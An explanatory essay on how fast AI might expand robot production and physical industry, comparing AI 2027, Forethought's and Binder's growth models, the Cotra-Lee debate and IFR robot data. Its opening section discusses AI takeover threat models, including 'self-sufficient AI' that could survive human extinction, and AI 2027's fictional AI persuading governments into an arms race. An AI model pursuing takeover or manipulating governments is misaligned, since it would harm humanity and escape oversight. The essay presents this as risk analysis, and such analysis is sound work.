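# Robot production, robot learning and factory building as evidence on how fast AI could expand physical industry

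## What the fast and slow views predict about robots and factories

Factories have used robots since the early 1960s. Most are jointed arms that weld, lift, paint or assemble, and each does a narrow job set up by an engineer. People design the robots, mine the metal for them, install them, bring them parts and repair them. AI has so far changed office work and software much more than it has changed this division of labor. Forecasters disagree by several decades about how long this division would last once AI could do most human thinking work.

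On the fast view, the number of robots and factories could from that point double about every year or faster. Its supporters often speak of an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories at an accelerating rate. On the slow view, hardware, construction, reliability and how quickly firms adopt new methods determine the speed, however capable AI becomes.

How fast AI could expand physical industry matters for judging how dangerous advanced AI could be, and how soon. AI runs on chips from factories that need electricity and ore, and human workers keep all of it going. An AI system that got rid of those workers today would soon lose its power supply. In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems, together with the robots, power plants, mines and chip factories behind them,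 that could go on making more copies of themselves "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Cotra argues that AI would have to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would not survive either. But Cotra also finds it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep control while it still depended on people for key physical tasks.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that a faster industrial explosion would bring forward the danger of an AI takeover, because many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. A faster explosion could also give the leading country a decisive military advantage.

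### A million robots a month

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed picture of the fast view, in a scenario that follows a fictional American AI company month by month. By December 2027 the company's AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. In 2028 the United States and China, each persuaded by its own AI that the other is building terrifying weapons, set up networks of special economic zones, where the government waives red tape and an AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move to the zones to build factories, and the AI instructs them in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes weapons or consumer goods, but most of it goes into expanding capacity further. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million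 new robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that the zone economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, and that it doubles faster than that because it can trade with the ordinary human economy.

One of their reasons is that car makers switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War, and governments redirected raw materials and transport to match. The authors imagine superintelligent planners doing the same faster. In their scenario, existing factories switch to making robots, the robots help build better factories, and those factories make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own supply of ore and energy.

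Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, sets out the wartime case in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and official support, talented managers, and an existing business with experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander expects a superintelligence to have all of these. Investors would be unlikely to refuse it money, and a government in a race with China could not risk holding back. By 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could have acquired factories by buying a car company. The scenario further supposes that a superintelligence would need one year to do what took the officials of the 1940s three. Alexander is sceptical of this, though only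 on the basis of "vague heuristics".

A stronger reason for doubt is that Willow Run made an aircraft that another company had already designed and flown. Nobody yet has a finished design for a robot that can do general factory and construction work, and in the scenario the superintelligence has to design one.

The other reason in *AI 2027* is based on weight. The scenario estimates that a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars within a year. An automated economy managed by superintelligent AI, making factory equipment instead of cars, might therefore reproduce itself in less than a year too, as long as raw materials held out. This argument is rough, because a car factory assembles parts from a long chain of suppliers, and the steelworks and foundries at the far end of that chain would also have to double. Calculations based on money rather than weight, such as Forethought's,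 do give a similar figure. *AI 2027* also mentions that some insects and plants double in weeks, to suggest that a year may not be the limit.

The authors have moved their dates back and then forward again since publication. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. These milestones concern thinking work, not manufacturing, but the team still seems to expect very rapid physical growth. In its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the scenario, describe its economic growth as "roughly doubling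 every year".

### Doubling time, output and stock

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It is a little over seven years at 10 per cent a year, two years at 41 per cent, and one year at 100 per cent. *AI 2027* says the modern economy doubles every twenty years or so, which means it grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. In the scenario, growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly thirty, to something over 100 per cent a year. The economy would then double in about a year.

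Doubling can refer to output, the number of robots that factories make in a year, or to stock, the number in existence. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, includes a simple case in which makers produce 1,000 robots this year, 2,000 next year and 4,000 the year after. Output doubles every year, while the stock goes from 1,000 to 3,000 to 7,000 if it starts from zero and no robot wears out.

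When many robots are already in use, output can grow much faster than the stock. If the world starts the year with 5 million robots and its factories make a million more, up from 500,000 the year before, output doubles but the stock grows by only a fifth. A doubling of robot sales is therefore weak evidence for a forecast that the number of robots will double. Forethought's figures are for the stock. By its count, the world's robots took six years to double most recently, or about 12 per cent growth a year, and it tentatively expects a doubling time on the order of a year once AI can direct all physical work. In *AI 2027*, the figure of a million robots a month measures output, while the one-year doubling time applies to the whole zone economy, including its factories and laboratories.

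### Why the slow view expects decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most general version of the slow view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. Their argument depends on separating four stages that most talk of "AI progress" treats as one. They define invention as the development of new AI methods, and innovation as turning those methods into applications people can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use an application. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require changes to organisations and laws.

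In robotics, a neural network that controls a mechanical hand better than its predecessors is an invention. A machine that can unload one company's lorries all night without dropping anything is an application. Adoption comes when the company buys a hundred of them and rearranges its loading bays. Each stage has its own speed limits, and faster invention does not remove the limits on later stages. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage a separate measure: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users for applications, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage. Under that scheme, a video of a robot folding laundry is evidence about invention but provides very little evidence about the later stages.

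Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is the electrification of factories. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they note that electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The delay arose because factory owners found that electrification by itself brought little gain in efficiency, not because they were stubborn. Efficiency rose when they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers to suit it. Firms in many industries had to learn how to do this by experiment.

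Self-driving cars are a more recent case, and closer to robotics. They improve through a loop in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions, which yields better data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, used a similar loop to teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself. The loop took more than two decades for cars, because a developer cannot safely put a thousand times as many half-trained cars on the road with each round. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but never write down, is a further obstacle. AI systems may have to acquire it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

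Narayanan and Kapoor think all this would remain true even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast. They also doubt the fast view's starting point, because they think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent, but their argument about adoption does not depend on that doubt. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, nor a disappointing model more sympathetic to it. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, because of institutional obstacles.

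Some of these delays might not carry over to an industrial explosion. A new factory on empty land, as in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, has no old layout to tear out and no established workforce to retrain, and there are few permits to wait for where the government has waived the rules. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks together would delay adoption in the industries that supply AI by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. She argues that AI companies are not heavily regulated consumer businesses, already automate whatever they can, and could buy up or replace suppliers that lag.

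This reply weakens the lesson of electrification, which was largely about redesigning existing factories. It does less to weaken the lesson of self-driving cars, because robots in a special zone would still have to learn from real work and would break things in the process, even with fewer bystanders around. The zones would also at first buy materials and parts from the ordinary economy, where the old limits on speed still apply.

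### From a working prototype to a hundred million robots

Lee's slow view comes from years of reporting on machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, though he suspects a mix of reliability, repair, human upkeep and thin margins. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has working technology, but Lee thinks it still needs years to build up its fleet.

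Lee would expect something similar from a humanoid robot, one with a roughly human form. Today's models can walk and dance, but they handle objects far less well than people do, since the human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just the right force. Lee is equally worried about upkeep. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out is of no economic use, however good its software. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

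That is faster than it sounds. In the same debate, Cotra uses a round figure of 10,000 humanoid robots a year for current production. If output doubled every year from there, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. So Lee's range is about what one would get from a small industry that doubled its output every year, which almost any manufacturer would consider exceptionally fast growth.

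*AI 2027* predicts a large robot industry sooner because its production does not start small. In the scenario, converting existing factories brings output to a million robots a month within about a year of superintelligence. That is 12 million a year, more than ten doublings above 10,000, though it includes many kinds of robots, not only humanoids. If output then doubled annually, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in the fourth year. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether wartime-style conversion would work for robots and on when Lee's 10 to 20 years begin. He thinks they have not begun, because the prototype does not exist.

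The two forecasts for self-sufficient AI differ accordingly. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years, and could arrive within five. Lee's median forecast is about 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never arriving.

Little of this gap concerns how intelligent AI will become. According to Cotra, Lee wrote in an earlier post that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, but that he expects it to lack the necessary bodies. Cotra suspects that current humanoid robots are unhelpful more because of poor control than poor hardware. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful and give manufacturers a reason to build many more.

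They also differ over tacit knowledge. Lee thinks it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on much of that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could recover the rest through reading and a period of trial and error. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has run anything like this experiment.

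Cotra's figure also allows for a superintelligence that skips humanoid robots and designs small self-replicating machines modeled on biology. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. A reader who does rule it out should expect self-sufficient AI somewhat later than Cotra does, even if she is right about robots.

### What slow robot growth can show before AI is capable enough

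In both *AI 2027* and Forethought's paper, the industrial explosion follows an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI's cognitive abilities that feeds on itself as AI takes over AI research. Forethought gives two reasons for this order. AI can learn office work from documents and screen recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. And a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. Cotra describes the same sequence in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI to become able to do AI research better without humans than with them, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's need. She thinks automating the production of AI would then mainly require installing it in enough places and building enough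 machines for it to operate.

The fast view is a claim about how fast physical industry could grow if AI becomes capable enough, so a person can hold it without expecting anything remarkable from robot makers in 2026.

A signpost is an observable result that is more probable if one view is true than if the other is, and its strength depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose AI has taken over most office work, and the output of useful robots then triples within two years. If, purely for illustration, this had a 60 per cent chance on the fast view and a 20 per cent chance on the slow one, the ratio is three to one, and a reader who began at even odds should now give the fast view 75 per cent. A year of modest robot growth while AI still cannot do most office work would be much weaker evidence. It might be 90 per cent likely on the slow view and 80 per cent likely on the fast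 one, which would move the same reader to only about 53 per cent for the slow view.

It is still a small move in the right direction. Forethought expects physical work to be automated gradually, so some of that automation should be visible early. A bigger robot industry, with more suppliers and more experienced engineers, would also give a superintelligence more to convert. If the industry stagnated for years before capable AI arrived, expanding it quickly afterward would be harder.

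Because the fast view is a conditional claim, its defenders can explain any disappointing year by saying that AI was not yet good enough. Dates make the claim easier to test, and its proponents have supplied some. Lifland and colleagues describe the AI they have in mind and give it a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, and Cotra allows about two years for physical and institutional delays in the AI industry. If AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks arrives by the end of 2027, and robot and factory numbers have barely changed by about 2030, that will be strong evidence against the fast view, unless governments or companies have deliberately held back the build-up. If no such AI arrives, flat robot figures for 2027 and 2028 will leave the claim largely untested.

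Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to diffuse over decades. In reply to *AI 2027*, they predict that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025, and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They say that no advance in AI methods would count against their view, but a doubling of the world's stock of working robots within a year or two of such an advance would be very hard to reconcile with it.

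## The argument that an automated economy could double in about a year

Comparing a car factory's weight with the weight of its cars gives only a crude idea of how fast factories could multiply. Government accounts of what factories own, buy and produce allow a better estimate. The argument that draws on them has four premises:

1. AI can direct any physical task.
2. Machines can replace all the labour that goes into making machines.
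3. Most output goes back into building more machines, factories and power plants.
4. No input runs short.

If all four hold, the growth rate depends on how much equipment it takes to produce a year's worth of new equipment. At present, growth is also limited by the supply of workers. New factories need them and they can't be manufactured, so there is little point in building factories much faster than the workforce grows. The industrial accounts of rich countries suggest that without this limit, the doubling time would be roughly one to two years.

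### What AI could do with human workers

In their Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones. In the second, robots and other machines take over all physical work, so factories can multiply without people. In the third, nanotechnology, atomic-scale machines build a very wide range of structures.

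Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise about tenfold in the first stage. Coaching by AI might double what each worker produces, since the best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average. Better planning might bring ordinary firms up to the level of the top ones, which produce about three times the average. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

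The threefold gain from better-run firms is probably too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts from 2026 by the physicist Damon Binder, assumes AI could close only about a third of the measured gap between manufacturing plants. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. For other industries, Binder assumes a gain of just 10 per cent. If the gain is 10 to 15 per cent instead of threefold, the same multiplication gives between four and five.

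Whatever its size, this gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. But it could come early because it requires no advance in robotics, and it would leave more industrial capacity for building the first robots.

### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways for the stage in which robots do all the work. They first calculate how long today's factories would take to produce new buildings and equipment worth as much as their existing ones. In 2022 American manufacturers owned buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion, and they added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The paper prints billions by mistake, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all the added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, it would match the existing stock in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

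That simple division supposes that new machines stand idle until the whole set is complete. If each machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the stock grows continuously at a rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in about 1.4 years. (With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the growth rate.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The ratio also leaves out the cost of labour, very roughly half the cost of making equipment, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They also suggest that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and they conclude that it would be roughly a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from AI management, and Binder's much lower estimate of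 the benefits of better management casts doubt on that factor. Without it, their estimate would stay close to two years, or 1.4 years with continuous reinvestment.

Their other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, at twice the average pace, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder assumes a cheaper robot and gets six weeks.

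Five months is too short, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, because the $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. A manufacturer might spread the cost of a building over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the manufacturer would have to recover the cost of each new factory from one year's robots, and this part of a robot's cost would rise about tenfold. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years. Both problems become small at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may account for half of a robot's cost.

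The paper puts less weight on this method, with good reason. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while it competes with people paid today's wages. Hundreds of millions of such robots would push wages for manual work far down, and each robot would then take longer to pay for itself, even if factories still built robots just as quickly. The payback time is better evidence of how eager investors would be to build the first robots than of how fast robots could multiply. The paper's summaries of the initial doubling time also differ somewhat, from on the order of a year in the main text to "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix.

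Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up from there. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They use animals to get a sense of the eventual limit, noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines, and recommends working out how long AI would need to develop each technology.

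### Binder's calculation for the whole supply chain

Manufacturing cannot double by itself, because factories buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which would have to grow as well. Some of that growth would take more capital, since a power station needs far more capital for each dollar of output than a car factory does. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) accounts for this using the US government's input-output tables, which record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owned. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points.

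The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. Suppose every industry grows at the same rate g. The steel industry's yearly output then has to supply all the steel that other industries use up, replace the steel in worn-out equipment, and provide the steel for new capacity. The same holds for every other product, which gives the equation

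x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the replacements for wear, and B the buildings and equipment it needs. The equation has a solution with positive output in every industry at only one growth rate, which is the maximum rate. Binder replaces the human workforce with two additional industries that supply robots and computing. In the central case, a $30,000 robot works almost nonstop and does the work of about four people.

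As a result, output doubles roughly every year, in an economy very different from today's. Machinery rises from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces what has worn out.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds complications. The following table converts the rates into doubling times in years, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

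| Included in the calculation | Equipment used as much as today | Equipment staffed round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The delays average six months for structures and one month for equipment. For consumption, Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, with settings that cut growth roughly in half. So the economy would double in about a year only if people reinvested almost everything. If they saved at more ordinary rates, doubling would take two or three years.

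Binder's essay also says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would have no significant effect on the growth rate. But in the technical tables, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if equipment is used as much as it is today. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but a little over half as fast as in the central case.

The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and found an average doubling time of 1.3 years, after excluding Ireland and Britain because of problems with their data. Germany had the longest doubling time, at 1.8 years. There were no reliable figures for China, but in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder guesses that its rate would be somewhat faster because its industry relies more on labour.

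For the same reason, Binder thinks that 2017 methods understate the possible speed. A 1947 steelworks used many workers and relatively little machinery. Robots would make labour cheap again, so these older methods would suit an automated economy, which could also do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. With such changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months. Some of the inputs have very little support, however. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could become, with no measurements to back the estimates.

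### Why building time matters

A model with only one industry makes it easier to see what delays do. Suppose the industry makes everything, including its own factories. It needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, uses up a share a of its output as inputs, and has to wait T years between paying for new capacity and using it. If output grows at rate g, it will be e^(gT) times as large by the time today's projects open, and the industry has to start enough building now to suit that larger size. New building therefore takes up a share g·k·e^(gT) of current output. Only 1 − a is available for it, so

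g·k·e^(gT) = 1 − a

If k = 1 and a = 0.5, output doubles every 1.4 years with no delay, every 2.0 years with a one-year delay, and every 2.9 years with a three-year delay. The formula leaves out wear, so the true times would be somewhat longer.

T is the average time between spending a dollar on a factory and the factory opening. It is shorter than the construction time because builders pay for a project as it progresses. If a factory takes two years to build, the average dollar is spent about one year before it opens.

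Long construction delays also reduce the value of other improvements, such as better factory designs. If AI designed factories that needed half as much capital, the doubling time would fall from 1.4 years to 0.7 with no delay, but only from 2.9 years to 2.0 with a three-year delay.

The effect is smaller in Binder's full model, where buildings make up only about half of the capital. With machines running round the clock and average delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, output doubles in 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years without any delay.

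### How long the first doubling would take

These growth rates apply to an economy already full of machine tools, steelworks and building sites. Today's American economy has too many houses, shops and offices, and too little heavy industry, to grow that fast immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest transition from today's economy to the fast-growing one, assuming that machines can replace every worker from the first day and that consumption never falls below today's level.

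Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because those industries start out small. Electricity takes longest because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. It doubles in 4.3 years if equipment runs as much as it does today. Running equipment around the clock would shorten this to 2.4 years, but realistic building delays lengthen it again to about four years. The next doubling takes only about two years, because by then most of the economy consists of industries that help it grow. Binder treats electricity as the best single indicator of the economy's size, and expects total production to take several years to double.

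The number of robots grows faster, from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year. So even if every premise held, robot numbers could grow explosively for several years while the rest of the economy did not.

In Binder's model, converting existing factories, as in *AI 2027*, does little to speed up growth in the whole economy. Reusing existing buildings and equipment makes electricity double at most a few months sooner. Much of the existing stock is housing, which can't help make machines, and most of the rest produces things that people still need. Conversion could still give robot production an early boost, because robot factories are only a small part of the modeled economy.

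The starting date is also uncertain. Binder starts counting the four years when AI and robots can already do every job, and assumes that investors begin redirecting money immediately. Any time spent developing those robots, or persuading investors that they work, must be added to the four years.

### Can AI learn what machinists know?

Tacit knowledge is a problem for the premise that AI can direct any physical task, as Lee suggested with his example of chip factories that had lost their staff. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, gives a smaller example from experience as a machinist. The task is to make a long brass part 3/16 of an inch across. Textbooks recommend several light cuts, but a part this thin bends or vibrates under the tool. Machinists learn from mentors that they can instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut down to the final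 diameter in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal holds the part steady.

Karvonen thinks it is hard to train AI on such knowledge. Machine shops do not write down the reasons for each step, because teaching a new worker in person is quicker. Some defects show up only years later, and a mistake with heavy machinery can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

In Karvonen's test in April 2025, every model failed to plan the machining of a fairly simple part, and most could not even describe its shape correctly. Models did better in a similar test in 2026, described in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the company Amodo, gave several models engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. Andy scored each plan on about 30 to 50 points, nearly all of which had to be right for the part to come out properly.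 Some plans for the easier part succeeded, but none did for the harder one. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, which stronger models have since overtaken, so the failures are poor evidence about what AI can do at the end of 2026. But planning is one of the easier parts of a machinist's job.

The data may be less scarce than Karvonen suggests. Andy suspects that machine shops have years of it on old hard drives, as drawings paired with the code that controlled the cutting. Karvonen also mentions that software can already simulate most machining well, though many other manufacturing processes lack good simulations.

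The need to acquire tacit knowledge seems more likely to delay an industrial explosion than to slow it down permanently. If AI had to learn a process by trial and error, the first factory of its kind would open late and produce less than planned, so both T and k in the one-industry formula would be higher. Later factories could use what the AI had learned at the first. The delay would be longest if the human experts had already left. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, the experts are still working and are filmed, so the recordings would capture some of what they have never written down.

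### Can machines do all the work?

The case for annual doubling depends most heavily on full automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links". If making robots still required a little human work, the number of people available to do it would eventually limit the supply of robots. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, provided that people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one.

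Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so under Binder's assumptions, incomplete automation might not matter for several years. The reply is less convincing if the remaining tasks require rare skills or people in particular places.

Binder accepts that the whole argument depends on this premise. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and accepts that this prediction may be right. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He argued that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

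Events before 2028 cannot test full automation directly, because even on the fastest forecasts people will still be doing much of the physical work. Until then, robots that learn new tasks and factories that need fewer people can provide only indirect evidence.

### How much output would go into growth?

In reply to comments on the paper, one of Forethought's authors acknowledged that their estimates assume all output goes into further growth. The real share is about 20 per cent. If it stayed there, each doubling would take five times as long, so a one-year doubling time would become five years.

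Binder considers a higher share likely. With half of output reinvested, the economy would double every 20 months, and a country that reinvested less than others would fall behind. For example, two equally large countries might each be able to grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

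A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* wondered who would want all these products, since at the growth rates under discussion someone would have to buy "a car every other day". Another reader answered that rival states in an arms race could absorb any amount of output. Peaceful sources of demand would also last for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. That consumption would slow growth, but the demand would give investors a reason to keep building.

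A low rate of saving matters less for the first doubling than for later ones. In the transition model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity output still doubles in under six years even if people consume 80 per cent of output, provided that equipment runs round the clock and building causes no delay. At first, growth depends more on how quickly the small machinery and metals industries can expand than on saving. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain at this stage.

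### Metals, oil and sunlight

The estimates all assume that doubling the machines and materials will double output, which economists call constant returns. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered nine objections, including production bottlenecks, to the idea that AI could speed up world economic growth about tenfold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises their work, and earlier work by Davidson, for relying on a growth model in which each additional unit of capital is as productive as the last. Its author expects AI to speed up technological progress, but forecasts far lower growth than they do. Constant returns are plausible only if every important input can multiply along with the machines, and raw materials are an obvious example of one that might not.

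Mines are slow to open. A commenter on Forethought's paper said that mines take, on average, more than a decade to go from exploration to a finished feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. A co-author replied that a three-year construction time does not rule out annual doubling, because builders could increase the number of mines eightfold in each three-year cycle.

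The one-industry formula contains the same factor of eight, because e^(gT) is 2 × 2 × 2 when T = 3 and there is one doubling a year. An industry that used up half its output as inputs could grow this fast with T = 3 only if it needed no more than about 9 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output. In Forethought's own figures, manufacturing needs about two dollars of capital for each dollar of value added. An economy could bear the expense of growing this fast in mining, which Binder puts at only about 1 per cent of output, but not in every industry at once.

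Metal ores would get poorer as growth continued. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that each tonne of copper would then need 1.4 times as much mining capital as today, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size. Iron would hardly be affected, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Poorer metal ores therefore reduce the growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year.

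Oil is a more serious problem. About half of the recoverable supply has already been used, and building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the rest. Binder estimates that the economy would double in about 1.4 years if it switched to nuclear power, or 1.5 years if it switched to solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Both figures assume 2030 costs and leave out building delays. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so a solar economy would probably take longer than 1.5 years to double.

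A commenter on Forethought's paper pointed out a further difficulty with solar power. Today's panels take between one and four years to generate the energy needed to make their replacements. An economy that put all its solar energy into making more panels would therefore take 0.7 to 2.8 years to double its solar power, and a real one would take longer because it would need energy for other things. Better technology could shorten this time. Epoch AI describes a later design by Binder, which has not been built, for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

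Davidson and Hadshar's broader reply is that resource shortages have never capped economic growth before. A commenter noted that the economy has grown by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000 since about 10,000 years ago. On that record, it would be surprising if a shortage stopped growth within the next factor of ten, but not especially surprising within the next factor of a thousand. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in little more than three years and a thousandfold in ten, leaving far less time to find substitutes than earlier generations had.

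### Small industries that could hold up large ones

All of these calculations use dollars to stand in for physical things. In Binder's model, the level of prices doesn't affect the result. If the price of steel doubled, a dollar's worth of machinery would contain twice as many dollars' worth of steel, but making a dollar's worth of steel would take half as many dollars' worth of machinery, so steel and machinery could still reproduce each other at the same speed. Prices can, however, change Forethought's ratio of capital to value added. The $2.6 trillion includes, for example, the profits of drug companies, which do not make machine tools.

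A harder problem for Binder's model is that it has to group products together. Even with about 400 industries, a broad category can hide a shortage of one specialised product, and the transition model has only 71 industries. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the most advanced computer chips might well be the main bottleneck, since their production is very complex and slow to expand. Another pointed to the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

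Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers could make up for long delays by expanding chip production more. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden in a larger category. The small share shows that an automated economy could afford many chip factories, but not how quickly anyone could build and equip them. Chips could still limit growth, because a shortage of one cheap part can stop an entire production line.

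## How many robots are made, and how they are counted

Binder's calculations start with robots that can do every job, but most robots made today do only one. The number of these robots has grown without superhuman AI, so current production figures give the pace that an industrial explosion would have to exceed.

The longest series comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, and covers industrial robots, mostly factory arms. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024. The number in use (the operational stock) grew by 9 per cent to 5 million. At these rates, yearly installations would double in about 6.6 years and the stock in about eight. Forethought gave six years for the stock's most recent doubling, which is a little faster.

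Many new robots only replace old ones. Growth of 9 per cent means factories had about 410,000 more robots in use than a year earlier, so roughly 190,000 of the year's new robots replaced ones that had gone out of service.

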